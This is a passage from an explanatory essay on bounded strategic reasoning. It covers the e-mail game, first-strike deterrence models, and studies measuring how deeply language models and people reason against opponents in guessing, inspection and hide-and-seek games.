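The generals in this story want to attack together, so their failure is inaction. Between adversaries, the joint action might instead be taking forces off alert, which is dangerous for a side that does it alone. If the same payoffs applied, both sides would stay on alert however many confirmations they exchanged over an unreliable link. This result also seems fairly robust to how the messages travel, and *Faulty Communication* finds that it holds with more realistic timing and more than two players. But changing who learns what can undo it. In *Coordination in an email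 game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players on equal terms, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough.

### Limited depth as a stabiliser

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real generals would behave this way after a long exchange. Strzalecki showed that they need not if they reason to a limited depth. If level-0 generals always attack, then in plain level-k reasoning every general attacks after enough messages, but the number needed grows with the general's level, so no single number is enough for everyone. Under the same assumption, in a cognitive hierarchy there is a number of messages after which generals of every depth attack.

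That number can be small. With the mean depth of 1.5 used earlier and one message in a hundred lost, the unravelling has stopped by the time A's computer has sent two messages and B's has received one. At that point a general attacks if the chance that the other stays put is below a third. Few opponents are deep enough to stay put, so a deep reasoner who knows this also attacks. Strzalecki proves that even players with no limit on their reasoning will attack, as long as they believe that fewer than a third of opponents are like themselves. Each player's belief about the other's depth therefore matters more than the player's own depth.

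The surprise-attack illustration behaves similarly. If the same population has d at 0.95 and step-0 sides attack only when their cost is negative, the chance of attack is 0.195 at step 1, 0.249 at step 2 and 0.276 at step 3, and it levels off at about 0.29 at deeper steps. Across the whole population, about one side in five attacks. A program able to carry the recursion through all thirteen steps would have no reason to do so against these opponents, but it would have good reason to do so against a copy of itself or any system that it believed would follow the chain to the end.

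Two of Strzalecki's caveats apply to both games. If level-0 generals never attack, nobody else does either, so the good outcome depends on a favourable starting assumption, as it did in the surprise-attack recursion. Experience may also remove the protection. Strzalecki describes an experiment by Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the e-mail game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. In later rounds, people waited for more messages before attacking, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned that others were reasoning more deeply, or they may have had more time to think about the game. Either explanation would be a concern for systems trained on simulated crises, although Camerer's subjects were people and did not control real weapons.

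### First-strike advantage and secure retaliation

All these spirals require that the sides can't see each other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström point out that making just one side's preferences public can be enough to stop the spiral in their model. In the illustration with d at 0.95, suppose everyone knows that side B's cost of attacking is 0.2. If B expects an attack only from the 10 per cent of opponents who would attack anyway, its expected loss from waiting is 0.095, which is less than 0.2, so it waits. Knowing this, side A attacks only if its own cost is negative. War is still possible, because both would attack if each were certain that the other was about to, but it is no longer the only equilibrium.

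The models also assume that both sides know how costs are distributed among possible opponents, and that one side's cost reveals nothing about the other's. Baliga and Sjöström defend the second assumption by arguing that a leader's motives are often domestic, such as prestige or the need to please a constituency. The assumption that both sides know the distribution is harder to defend for two governments, or two automated systems, that have never fought. A side that overestimates how many possible opponents would attack regardless of what it does can start a spiral that would not occur if it knew the true distribution.

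The outcome then depends on d, which measures how much worse off a side is for having waited, not how destructive the war would be. Schelling observed that if each country can obliterate the other, neither gains much by outliving its enemy by a day. Striking first matters when it might destroy the victim's power to retaliate. He therefore called a balance of terror stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. Similarly, in the Old West, either of two gunmen could kill the other, so it was urgent to shoot first. If both had been sure of living long enough to return fire with steady aim, neither would have needed to hurry.

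Secure retaliatory forces lower d because a side can wait without losing its ability to respond. In the illustration, cutting d from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces the chance of attack from 1 to 0.5, and a further cut to 0.5 reduces it to 0.2. Secure forces also reduce the need to react quickly to a warning that may be false, which weakens the case for handing the decision to a fast automated system. Nobody has measured d for a real pair of adversaries, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

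Schelling concluded, contrary to ordinary ideas of disarmament, that each side should want the other's missile submarines to be safe too, since an enemy that fears for its deterrent has a motive to strike early. He also concluded that more missiles can be safer than fewer. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. At higher numbers, a rival would therefore have to cheat on an arms limit on a far larger scale to gain a disarming first strike. Schelling called this example greatly simplified, and too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races.

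Lowering d prevents only the attacks that come from fear. Even at d = 0, the 10 per cent of sides with a negative cost still attack. Only raising the cost of attacking, which is deterrence in the ordinary sense, can stop them. A retaliatory force that is sure to survive also raises that cost. If it added 0.1 to every side's cost, no side would gain by attacking an opponent that waits. The recursion would then start at zero and stay there, even at d = 0.95.

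## Language models in number-guessing games

Following the surprise-attack recursion to its end made sense only if a player expected its opponent to do the same. What language models expect of their opponents therefore matters as much as how far they can reason. Researchers have tried to measure both with two games in which the number a player chooses indicates its depth of reasoning.

In the guessing game introduced earlier, the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. Guesses at higher levels approach the equilibrium at 0.

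In the 11–20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised, two players each ask for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. A level-0 player asks for 20, the most anyone can get without thinking about the opponent. A level-1 player asks for 19 and expects to earn 39.

| Level | Guessing game | 11–20 game |
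|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 20 |

Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the chain of best replies starts again. Like the patrol game, the 11–20 game has only a mixed equilibrium. In equilibrium, players ask for 15 and 16 a quarter of the time each and for higher amounts less often. They earn 20 on average, the same as a level-0 player who always asks for 20.

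### Why the equilibrium guess loses

Suppose eleven people play the guessing game. Two guess 50, five guess 33, three guess 22 and one guesses 0, the equilibrium. The average is 30.1 and the target is 20.1, so the three who guessed 22 share the prize. The equilibrium player misses by 20, while the level-1 players, who guessed 33, miss by only 13. If the equilibrium player had guessed 21 instead, the target would have been 21.3 and that player would have won outright.

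This penalty disappears when only two people play, because the lower guess is always closer to two thirds of their average, so 0 never loses. The two-player version therefore cannot detect overthinking, which is a drawback for studying deterrence between two sides. The 11–20 game can detect it, because against an opponent who asks for 20, a level-1 player earns 39, a level-2 player 18 and a level-5 player 15.

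### How deep the models go

Kader and Lee collected 100 independent answers to each one-shot game from each of six models, released between 2023 and 2025. Three were standard models and three were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The table gives the mean number of steps (τ) that they estimated by fitting a cognitive hierarchy. They took the human figures from earlier experiments. In the game with separate targets, two players each try to hit their own multiple of the other's guess.

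| | Guessing, target 2/3 | Guessing, target 4/3 | Guessing, two players | Separate targets | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | not run | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
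| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Reasoning models generally reasoned at higher levels than standard ones in the guessing games. In the 11–20 game, most of the models reasoned at much lower levels than people, who were mainly at levels 2 and 3, and two of the reasoning models often chose 20 or a seemingly random number. Gemini 2.0 was an exception, though the table doesn't show this. Many of its answers were at high levels, but its answers were scattered, which the cognitive hierarchy model fits badly, so its estimated mean level was only 1.

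These figures are too unstable to treat reasoning depth as a fixed property of a model. The same method puts people at 0 in one game and above 3 in another, and Claude Sonnet 4's estimate of 4.00 has a confidence interval of 0 to 4.23. Other researchers have found that models reason less deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, agents played the guessing game at levels 0 to 1.

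*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Teo (2026), shows that a model's guess can be a misleading measure of how many steps it reasoned. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as size increased, but the largest model answered 44.44 almost every time. That is less than one step from 50, but it is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from a different starting point. Compressing the 3-billion-parameter model to four bits per parameter instead of eight lowered its average guess from about 44.5 to about 0.9, apparently ten steps deep, without any sign of deeper reasoning.

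Teo also found that copies of one model tend to guess the same one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread across several levels. If that carries over to the standoff, two sides using the same model would often reason to the same depth. In plain level-k reasoning, they would both hold back or both press, depending on whether the depth was odd or even.

### Games designed to rule out memory

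Textbooks and papers have discussed the guessing game for decades, so a model that answers 0 or 22 may be repeating something from its training data. Kader and Lee's version, with a target of four thirds of the average, is a simple check for this. The reasoning is the same, except that guesses climb towards 100. Five of the six models dropped to zero steps of reasoning, and Kader and Lee suspect that their training data mostly contained the downward version. But people also did badly, so a low score does not prove memorisation.

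Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models with games altered so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. They also required each level up to a set depth to produce a different choice. The standoff game would fail this requirement because all odd levels hold back. Zhang and Sarkar object that earlier researchers did not check whether their games met it. Their examples include CHBench, a 2025 benchmark that fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models up to level 4, and a study that estimated depth with a truncated quantal response model, in which players choose actions with higher payoffs more often but not always.

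In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for a number from 50 to 70 and get the main bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than their opponent. They also invented a game in which five players sit in a ring and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player gets 10 extra for asking for exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour and 3 extra for asking for exactly 7 more than the right-hand neighbour. The choices from level 0 to level 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that just continued the initial pattern of subtracting 3 would answer 8 at level 4 instead of 18.

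Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In some trials they described the opponent's level, and in others they showed the model 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the range across the four models.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Altered 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
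| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which both sides pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Splitting a prize of 20 by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Memory or simple extrapolation can't easily explain the ring game results. The results show that models can follow a long chain when told its length, but not that models would choose the right length themselves.

Sonnet had the lowest scores when told its opponent's level because, beyond the first few levels, it usually stopped one level short, though its individual steps were correct. In the altered 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60, and the right reply of 58 earns 82. Stopping one level short and also asking for 60 earns only 60. In the standoff, the same mistake would make Sonnet press instead of holding back.

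Depth may not have caused that slip, because the wording of the prompts changed at the same level where Sonnet began to fall short. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language, such as "a moderately sophisticated thinker" who assumes the other player is a basic strategist. From level 4, they gave the level number and a definition of level-k reasoning. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. The good scores at deep levels therefore came from prompts that explained the procedure.

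Accuracy fell sharply in two games when models had to infer an opponent's level from its past moves, but the scoring probably exaggerates the failure. The past moves were noisy, yet Zhang and Sarkar scored answers as if the opponent always made the choice for its level. In the altered 11–20 game, the noise formula implies that a level-9 opponent asks for 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. The reply scored as correct, 50, then earns about 68 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, and Zhang and Sarkar counted those answers as wrong.

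The same problem affects the other games. Against a noisy level-1 opponent in the prize-splitting game, the answer scored as correct, 18, earns about 6 on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. In the auction, the best reply to a random bidder is the highest bid allowed, which is scored as ten levels deep. Zhang and Sarkar report that models went several steps too far against level-0 opponents when past moves were their only information about the opponent, but some of that apparent overthinking may have been sensible play.

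### Reasoning or following the trend

Models also change their guesses over repeated rounds. Kader and Lee had each model play ten rounds of the guessing game against ten copies of itself, and announced the average and the target after each round. Guesses fell, and by the end every model except Gemini 1.5 was guessing close to 0. When the target was four thirds of the average, the same five models raised their guesses to 100, although nearly all of them had shown no reasoning in the one-shot version.

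This does not necessarily mean that the models learned to reason more deeply. A player who starts at 33 and then repeats the previous round's target will guess 0.9 in round ten. Playing against copies also hides overthinking, because very low guesses do well when everyone else's guesses are falling towards 0 too. Experiments with scripted opponents address whether models adjust to an opponent whose depth of reasoning stays fixed.

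Teo argues that each model retrieves a level of reasoning associated with the type of game and keeps to it, without reasoning within the game. Teo ran the guessing game only once per agent, so the evidence comes from a different, repeated game. Four players received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while contributions from models of every size rose slightly. The largest model usually kept contributing even when told that the round was the last, though a self-interested player would have stopped. But a trained tendency to cooperate could produce the same pattern, and Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round.

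Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, designed an experiment to test whether models reason recursively or extrapolate from past data. Fifty copies of GPT-5 each decided whether to join a project at an announced price, and joining was worth more if others joined too. The equilibrium number of participants depends only on the current price, so the order of past prices should make no difference to models that reason their way to it. Models that extrapolate should do better when prices have moved steadily in one direction.

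When prices rose steadily and dependence on others was weak, three rounds of history cut the typical error from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When prices jumped up and down in shrinking swings, the error with history was 6.5 to 7.3, about the same as the 6.7 without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly extrapolating. Their other jumping sequence, with growing swings, fits that conclusion less well, because history reduced the error from 17.2 to 3.3. The order of past prices clearly affected the models, but history sometimes helped even when prices were irregular.

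The equilibrium is also a questionable standard here. If the other 49 agents are not playing it, a good reasoner shouldn't either, and past rounds are the best evidence of what they will do. Using history is a fault only if the model treats a price trend as a fact about its opponents.

### Guessing against people

Judging whether a model overthinks requires comparing its guesses with those of its actual opponents, not with the equilibrium. In the peer-reviewed paper *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the guessing game that people had already played, collecting 50 answers per model for each version. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports that people averaged 36.73 in the standard game, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24.

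All five models guessed lower than people, but not all of them overthought. The target was 24.5, two thirds of the human average of 36.73, and the highest model average was only about 2 below it. An average of 2.80 was far too low, because it would be a good guess only if the other players averaged about 4. A model that guessed this low either expected people to be almost perfectly rational or was repeating the textbook answer. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, so the target was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72, close to ideal, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00.

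According to Dolan, the models also guessed higher when the prompt gave them a character who was angry or poor at reflective thinking. This shows they can play at different depths, although the prompts described the player, not the opponent. In the two-player version, none of the models identified 0 in their explanations as the guess that can never lose.

People may also expect too much of machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a paid laboratory experiment in which people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and chose 0 more often. Because the models' own guesses vary widely, choosing such low numbers would sometimes be a mistake.

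Some language models play close to the equilibrium against people whose choices are far from it, others predict people quite well, and several reason too shallowly in the 11–20 game, so the evidence does not show that models overthink as a rule. Telling a model who its opponent is generally helps. The risk of overthinking is greatest when a capable model has no description of its opponent and no record of past play, because nothing corrects its assumption about how deeply the opponent reasons.

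A better test would count how often a model wins, and *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this by entering models in recorded guessing games between people. Across its wider set of tasks and 20 models, general-purpose models predicted the average human response relatively well but tended to underestimate how much people differ.

### Expecting too much reflection in a crisis

Underestimating those differences could be dangerous in deterrence, where a small minority of opponents may decide the outcome. In the standoff where B moves second and has threatened to press if A does, a program playing as A that predicts the equilibrium reply will predict that B backs down, so it will press for a predicted gain of 1.

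But a less reflective opponent may not realize that it would lose less by backing down. It may retaliate out of anger, or because of standing orders that nobody has reconsidered. If three opponents in ten would retaliate, A would lose heavily by pressing, 2.3 on average, even though the program would predict most opponents correctly.

B's threat would then fail to deter even though B meant it, because the program had reasoned to an answer that B never reached. None of these experiments involved threats or military decisions, so nobody knows how often a deployed system would make this error. Zhang and Sarkar's models did respond to descriptions of their opponents and to records of 30 past moves. In a first crisis there would be no such record, so a system would have to estimate the chance of retaliation from its developers' assumptions about the other side.

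## Agents with nested beliefs against opponents of known depth

A record of past play would let such a system check its developers' assumptions about an opponent's depth. For each past move, a program can work out what an opponent of each depth would have done, compare that with what the opponent did, and give more weight to the depths that fit. Researchers have built agents that work this way. They have also tested whether people and language models can find the right depth from the moves alone when playing against bots that always reason to the same depth.

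### Running the opponent's calculation

Take the defender's program in the patrol game, with a new log of ten nights. The intruder went south on seven of them, and the boat guarded the north on six. The program makes a separate forecast for each order of theory of mind:

1. Order 0 counts the intruder's past choices. The intruder usually goes south, so the forecast is south.
2. Order 1 runs order 0 from the intruder's seat. An intruder who counted the boat's nights would expect it in the north, so the forecast is south again.
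3. Order 2 runs order 1 from the intruder's seat. An order-1 intruder would expect the defender to count the seven southern nights and guard the south, so the forecast is north.

The program must then decide how much to trust each forecast. In the ToMk model, one of several that Sohail and colleagues fitted to the choices of people and language models, the agent keeps a confidence in each order and blends the forecasts accordingly. In a simple version, an order-1 agent weights its order-1 forecast by its confidence in order 1 and gives the remaining weight to the order-0 forecast. Confidence moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a correct forecast and towards 0 after a wrong one. With a fraction of 0.2, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.6 or 0.4. If the intruder goes north tonight, the program's confidence in order 2 rises and its confidence in order 1 falls.

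Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, built agents that use Bayes' rule instead. These agents hold a probability for each order the opponent might have, and update it according to how likely an opponent of that order was to make the observed move. Suppose orders 0 and 1 start out equally likely. If an order-0 opponent had a 0.3 chance of making the move and an order-1 opponent had a 0.8 chance, the probability of order 1 rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The agent also has to infer the hidden beliefs and preferences behind the opponent's moves.

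Both designs can reason less deeply than their limit. An order-2 agent will start to act like an order-1 agent once it has seen enough of an order-0 opponent, so unlike a plain level-2 player, it can correct its overthinking. But neither design allows for an opponent that reasons as deeply as the agent itself. An order-2 agent considers only orders 0 and 1, so it will always misjudge the depth of another order-2 agent.

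### The cost of each further order

To predict a nested agent exactly, an observer has to track everything the agent tracks. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used Bayesian agents of this kind as opponents for language models and counted the numbers that describe an agent's state at a given moment, finding 2 for order 0, 13 for order 1 and 37 for order 2. These counts fit a pattern in which each order contains a copy of every order below it, plus 11 further numbers per copy. If the pattern continued, order 3 would need 85 numbers and order 4 would need 181.

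Xie and colleagues constructed pairs of states in which an agent gave the same probability but would update it differently after the next move, so recording only its current forecast is not enough to predict its later ones. Similarly, an analyst might know that an adversary puts the chance of resistance at 30 per cent without knowing how the next incident would change that figure.

Researchers knew about this difficulty long before language models. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published the interactive POMDP, a method for planning alongside other agents. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world and plans with probabilities over the possible states. The interactive version adds the other agents' beliefs to the state. Those include beliefs about the first agent, so the nesting could continue forever,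 and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a chosen level. If the agent considers M possible models of its opponent at each level, planning at level l takes roughly as much work as solving M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which can be hard to solve.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards, looked for methods that need less computation. Ying Wen and colleagues introduced one, generalised recursive reasoning (GR2), in 2019. Instead of modelling nested beliefs explicitly, GR2 trains a chain of policies, each responding to the one below, up to a depth the developer chooses. One variant responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, as a player does in the cognitive hierarchy model. The depth limit keeps the computation manageable, but it also fixes in advance the deepest opponent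 reasoning the agent can account for.

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2024) applied a similar scheme to GPT-4 through prompts alone. To anticipate one step, the program asks the model in a fresh session what each opponent will do, then supplies those predictions and asks for the player's own move. To anticipate two steps, it first predicts what each opponent would expect everyone else to do. In a five-player game, following this algorithm literally takes 5 model calls per move for one step, 21 for two and 85 for three.

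### What each further order earns

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested whether this extra work pays. They set agents of different orders against each other in four games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Any player could guarantee an average of zero in these games by choosing at random, so a deeper agent could profit only from patterns in its opponent's play.

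Rock-paper-scissors was the simplest of the four games. The second game had five actions, each beaten by exactly one other. It tested whether a shortage of actions limits deeper reasoning, because with few actions the chain of best replies soon repeats itself, as it did in the patrol game. In the third game, two actions beat each action, so even an agent that correctly predicts what its opponent expects can't be sure how the opponent will reply. The fourth was a bidding game over five rounds, in which each player had tokens worth 1 to 5 and could use each token only once.

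In all four, order-1 and order-2 agents clearly outperformed opponents of lower order, while order 3 added comparatively little. A shortage of actions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. De Weerd and colleagues found a similar result outside pure competition, in trading simulations described in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014). Order 1 helped agents make better trade offers, order 2 helped further by letting them take competing offers into account, and returns diminished beyond that.

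Devaine and colleagues found that an agent can also earn less by reasoning more deeply than it needs to. They ran all 25 pairings of orders 0 to 4 for 512 rounds, and repeated each pairing 500 times. In one of their games, hide and seek, the deeper agent always won, but it earned less as the gap between orders widened. An order-4 agent therefore earned less against an order-0 opponent than an order-1 agent did.

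Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. An order-1 agent assumes that it faces order 0, which is correct here. An order-4 agent has to work out from noisy moves which of four orders it faces, so its forecasts are less accurate. Greater depth was still an advantage overall in this game. When they simulated evolution, with successful agents multiplying, order 4 eventually replaced all the others in pure competition. In a game that rewarded coordination, the population settled on a mixture of orders 1 and 2.

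Other evolutionary models favour limited reasoning depth under some conditions. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either end the game with the larger share or pass and let the total grow. Players with bounded reasoning flourished under conditions that included players sometimes making reasoning mistakes.

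GPT-4's results under Zhang and colleagues' prompts point in the same direction, but only weakly. Five players each tried to guess 0.8 of the group's average. Against four opponents with no special prompt, a player using one step of anticipation won 82 per cent of rounds and a player using two steps won 77 per cent. When the opponents themselves used one step, the second step raised the share from 52 to 60 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop from 82 to 77 per cent shows overthinking, but each pairing had only ten games of ten rounds, so differences of this size could easily be chance. In their other game, an auction for water in a drought, the second step gave a clearer gain against one-step opponents, raising survival from 6.8 to 8.3 rounds, but made no difference against opponents with no special prompt.

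People also seem to reason one or two steps deep when they expect to meet the same opponent again. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They applied level-k reasoning to a player's plan for the whole game, such as cooperating until the other side defects, rather than to each round separately. They classified a substantial fraction of subjects as level 1 or level 2, based on the plans subjects chose and the plans they expected of others. Cognitive ability and experience both predicted higher levels. A government's policy on retaliation is also a plan of this kind, although the subjects were playing an abstract game with no adversary to deter.

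### People and language models against bots

Sohail and colleagues compared 2,099 language-model agents with 251 people in two repeated games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. An employee who becomes predictable loses, like the intruder in the patrol game.

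A person or language model played the employee for 150 rounds against a bot employer. The bot used second-order reasoning, with settings taken from earlier data on people. It tracked how often the employee worked and how its own inspections would change what the employee expected. In one condition, the language model chose its action directly. In the other, it first predicted the employer's choice, and the program then picked the best reply to that prediction. The table gives average points per round. The reported scores imply that a right choice earned 50 points and a wrong one nothing, so tossing a coin would earn 25 on average.

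| Employee | Standard prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not run |
| People | about 27 | not run |

With the standard prompt, the three older models did much worse than a coin flip. Two were very easy to predict. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5 per cent, so the bot gained by inspecting. All three varied their choices more when they had to make a prediction. People, GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about equally well, but none beat the coin flip by as much as 3 points.

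Sohail and colleagues then fitted mathematical models of different orders to each group's choices. A second-order model fitted people and GPT-5 best. It also fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini best when they made predictions first, but Gemini's predictions were right less often than chance, so a good fit to a second-order model doesn't show that a player predicts its opponent well. The best-fitting model can also describe the behaviour poorly. A model that learns only from rewards fitted DeepSeek best with the standard prompt, but a simulation of that model worked in 66 per cent of rounds.

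The second game was rock-paper-scissors against bots of order 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds each. Players gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. People faced all three bots in turn, while each copy of a language model faced only one. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z for the language models, which tend to favour particular moves when given the usual names.

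GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every bot. Its score rose by 0.057 points per round, or about 2.3 points over 40 rounds, with each extra order of depth in the bots. People's scores fell by about 1.3 points with each extra order. DeepSeek's fell by 9.3 points with the standard prompt and by 4.6 when it made predictions first.

To test whether players adapted to the bots' depth, Sohail and colleagues used a model that estimates, round by round, how deeply a player thinks its opponent is reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 mostly reasoned one step deeper than each bot, which is the right amount. People clearly did so against the order-0 bot, but only partly against the order-1 bot and not against the order-2 bot.

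This suggests that GPT-5 won by finding the right depth, but the evidence has gaps. The analysis left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which no single depth was clearly the most likely. Within each group, players who matched the bot's depth more often did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 also had practical advantages. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, while people had to remember past rounds and choose within three seconds. It is unclear why deeper bots were easier for GPT-5, and part of the effect may come from how regular each bot's moves were rather than its depth.

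### Winning without an accurate forecast

Sohail and colleagues had to infer players' beliefs from their choices, but Xie and colleagues could score forecasts directly because their software recorded what each bot expected and how likely it was to make each move. Their game was also hide and seek, with the seeker as the patrol game's defender and the hider as its intruder. Each match lasted 50 rounds, and the winner of each round took 1 point from the loser.

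They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to choose the best reply in recorded games. Its score against an order-2 bot rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Another version, trained to write out a prediction as well as a choice, also played better in both roles. On six recorded matches, however, the probabilities it gave for the bot's next move had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50 per cent.

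A program can play well here with bad forecasts because its choice depends only on which channel it thinks the intruder is more likely to take. If the intruder will go south with probability 0.55, a program that puts the probability at 0.95 still guards the right channel. In the standoff, pressing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side presses is below 10 per cent. A program that learned only to tell likely from unlikely moves would treat a 5 per cent chance and a 15 per cent chance alike, although it should press only in the first case. A good record in games like hide and seek is therefore weak evidence that a system could judge whether a threat is credible.

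Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 to see which part of the task was difficult. When they gave it the bot's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the bot's next move to within 0.001 on 96 per cent of 54 scheduled decisions. When it had only the history of play, its estimates of what the bot expected were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. On another set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 made the best choice 36 times using its own estimates and 52 times when given the bot's true beliefs. It could therefore use an accurate model of its opponent far more reliably than it could build one. Zhang and Sarkar's models had shown a similar gap in some games.

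Prompts that required GPT-5.4 to report deeper nested beliefs did not consistently improve its forecasts. Predicting first, which helped in the inspection game, also did not help in every setting. It raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points per match when the model played hider against the order-2 bot, but had no clear effect when it played seeker. A similar prompt lowered a larger Qwen model's score by 27 to 32 points against a simple bot that repeated winning moves and switched after losing.

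These diagnostic tests were small, some covering only six matches, and all used the same game. They show that a winning score does not establish that GPT-5 had an accurate model of the bots in rock-paper-scissors. The tests cannot rule out that it had one, because Sohail and colleagues never asked it for probabilities.

### When both sides adjust

The bots in Sohail and colleagues' study tracked the player's moves, and the deeper ones also modelled the player's expectations, but each bot kept to a fixed depth however deeply the player reasoned. A player that found the right depth could therefore keep using it, whereas an opponent that was also searching might change its own depth as soon as the player found the right one. The order-2 bot in Xie and colleagues' study was somewhat more flexible, because it weighed up whether the player was order 0 or order 1 and replied accordingly. But its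 maximum depth was fixed, and it could not allow for a player that reasoned as deeply as it did.

Another of their results hints at how much an opponent's ability to adapt matters. A model they trained by reinforcement learning scored 38 points as seeker and 33 as hider against the simple bot that repeats winning moves. It roughly broke even against the order-2 bot. It lost 9 points as seeker and 18 as hider against GPT-5.4, which could adapt in ways the training had not covered.

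The simulations by Devaine and colleagues included pairs in which both agents learned, and agents of equal order misjudged each other, as their design requires. In hide and seek, each agent of order 2 or above almost always concluded that the other was exactly one order below it, and their forecasts were no better than guesses. Mutual misjudgement does little harm in a game like this, because each agent's payoff still averages about zero.

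Agents of equal depth can fail to coordinate even when they have a common interest. Devaine and colleagues also used battle of the sexes, in which both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. Pairs of order-0 agents and pairs of order-1 agents failed to coordinate, while pairs of different orders did much better. Pairs of order-2 agents also coordinated, because one came to believe that it faced order 0 and the other that it faced order 1. These false beliefs led them to act like agents of different orders.

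The standoff also has two pure equilibria that each favour a different side, so a similar failure could cause collisions. Devaine and colleagues did not simulate the standoff, but a simplified version without randomness shows the mechanism. Suppose two order-0 programs meet repeatedly, and each presses only if the other has pressed in fewer than a tenth of past rounds. Both press in the first round and collide. Each then holds back until the other's rate of pressing falls below a tenth, which happens for both at once, so they collide again in rounds 12, 22 and 32. Each program presses about one time in ten, just as in the mixed equilibrium. But because they always press together, each loses about 1 point per round on average, ten times the loss in the mixed equilibrium.

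If one of the programs is order 1, there are no further collisions. After the first round, the order-1 program predicts that its record of pressing will make the other hold back, so it presses every time and gains a point per round at the other's expense.

Two order-1 programs do worse than two order-0 programs. Both press in the first round, so each predicts that the other will hold back, and they collide again in the second. The confidence rule described earlier does not stop the collisions. If both programs start with full confidence in order 1 and adjust it by a fifth after each forecast, they hold back for two rounds after a collision. Their forecasts come true during those rounds, which restores their confidence, so they press again and collide every third round.

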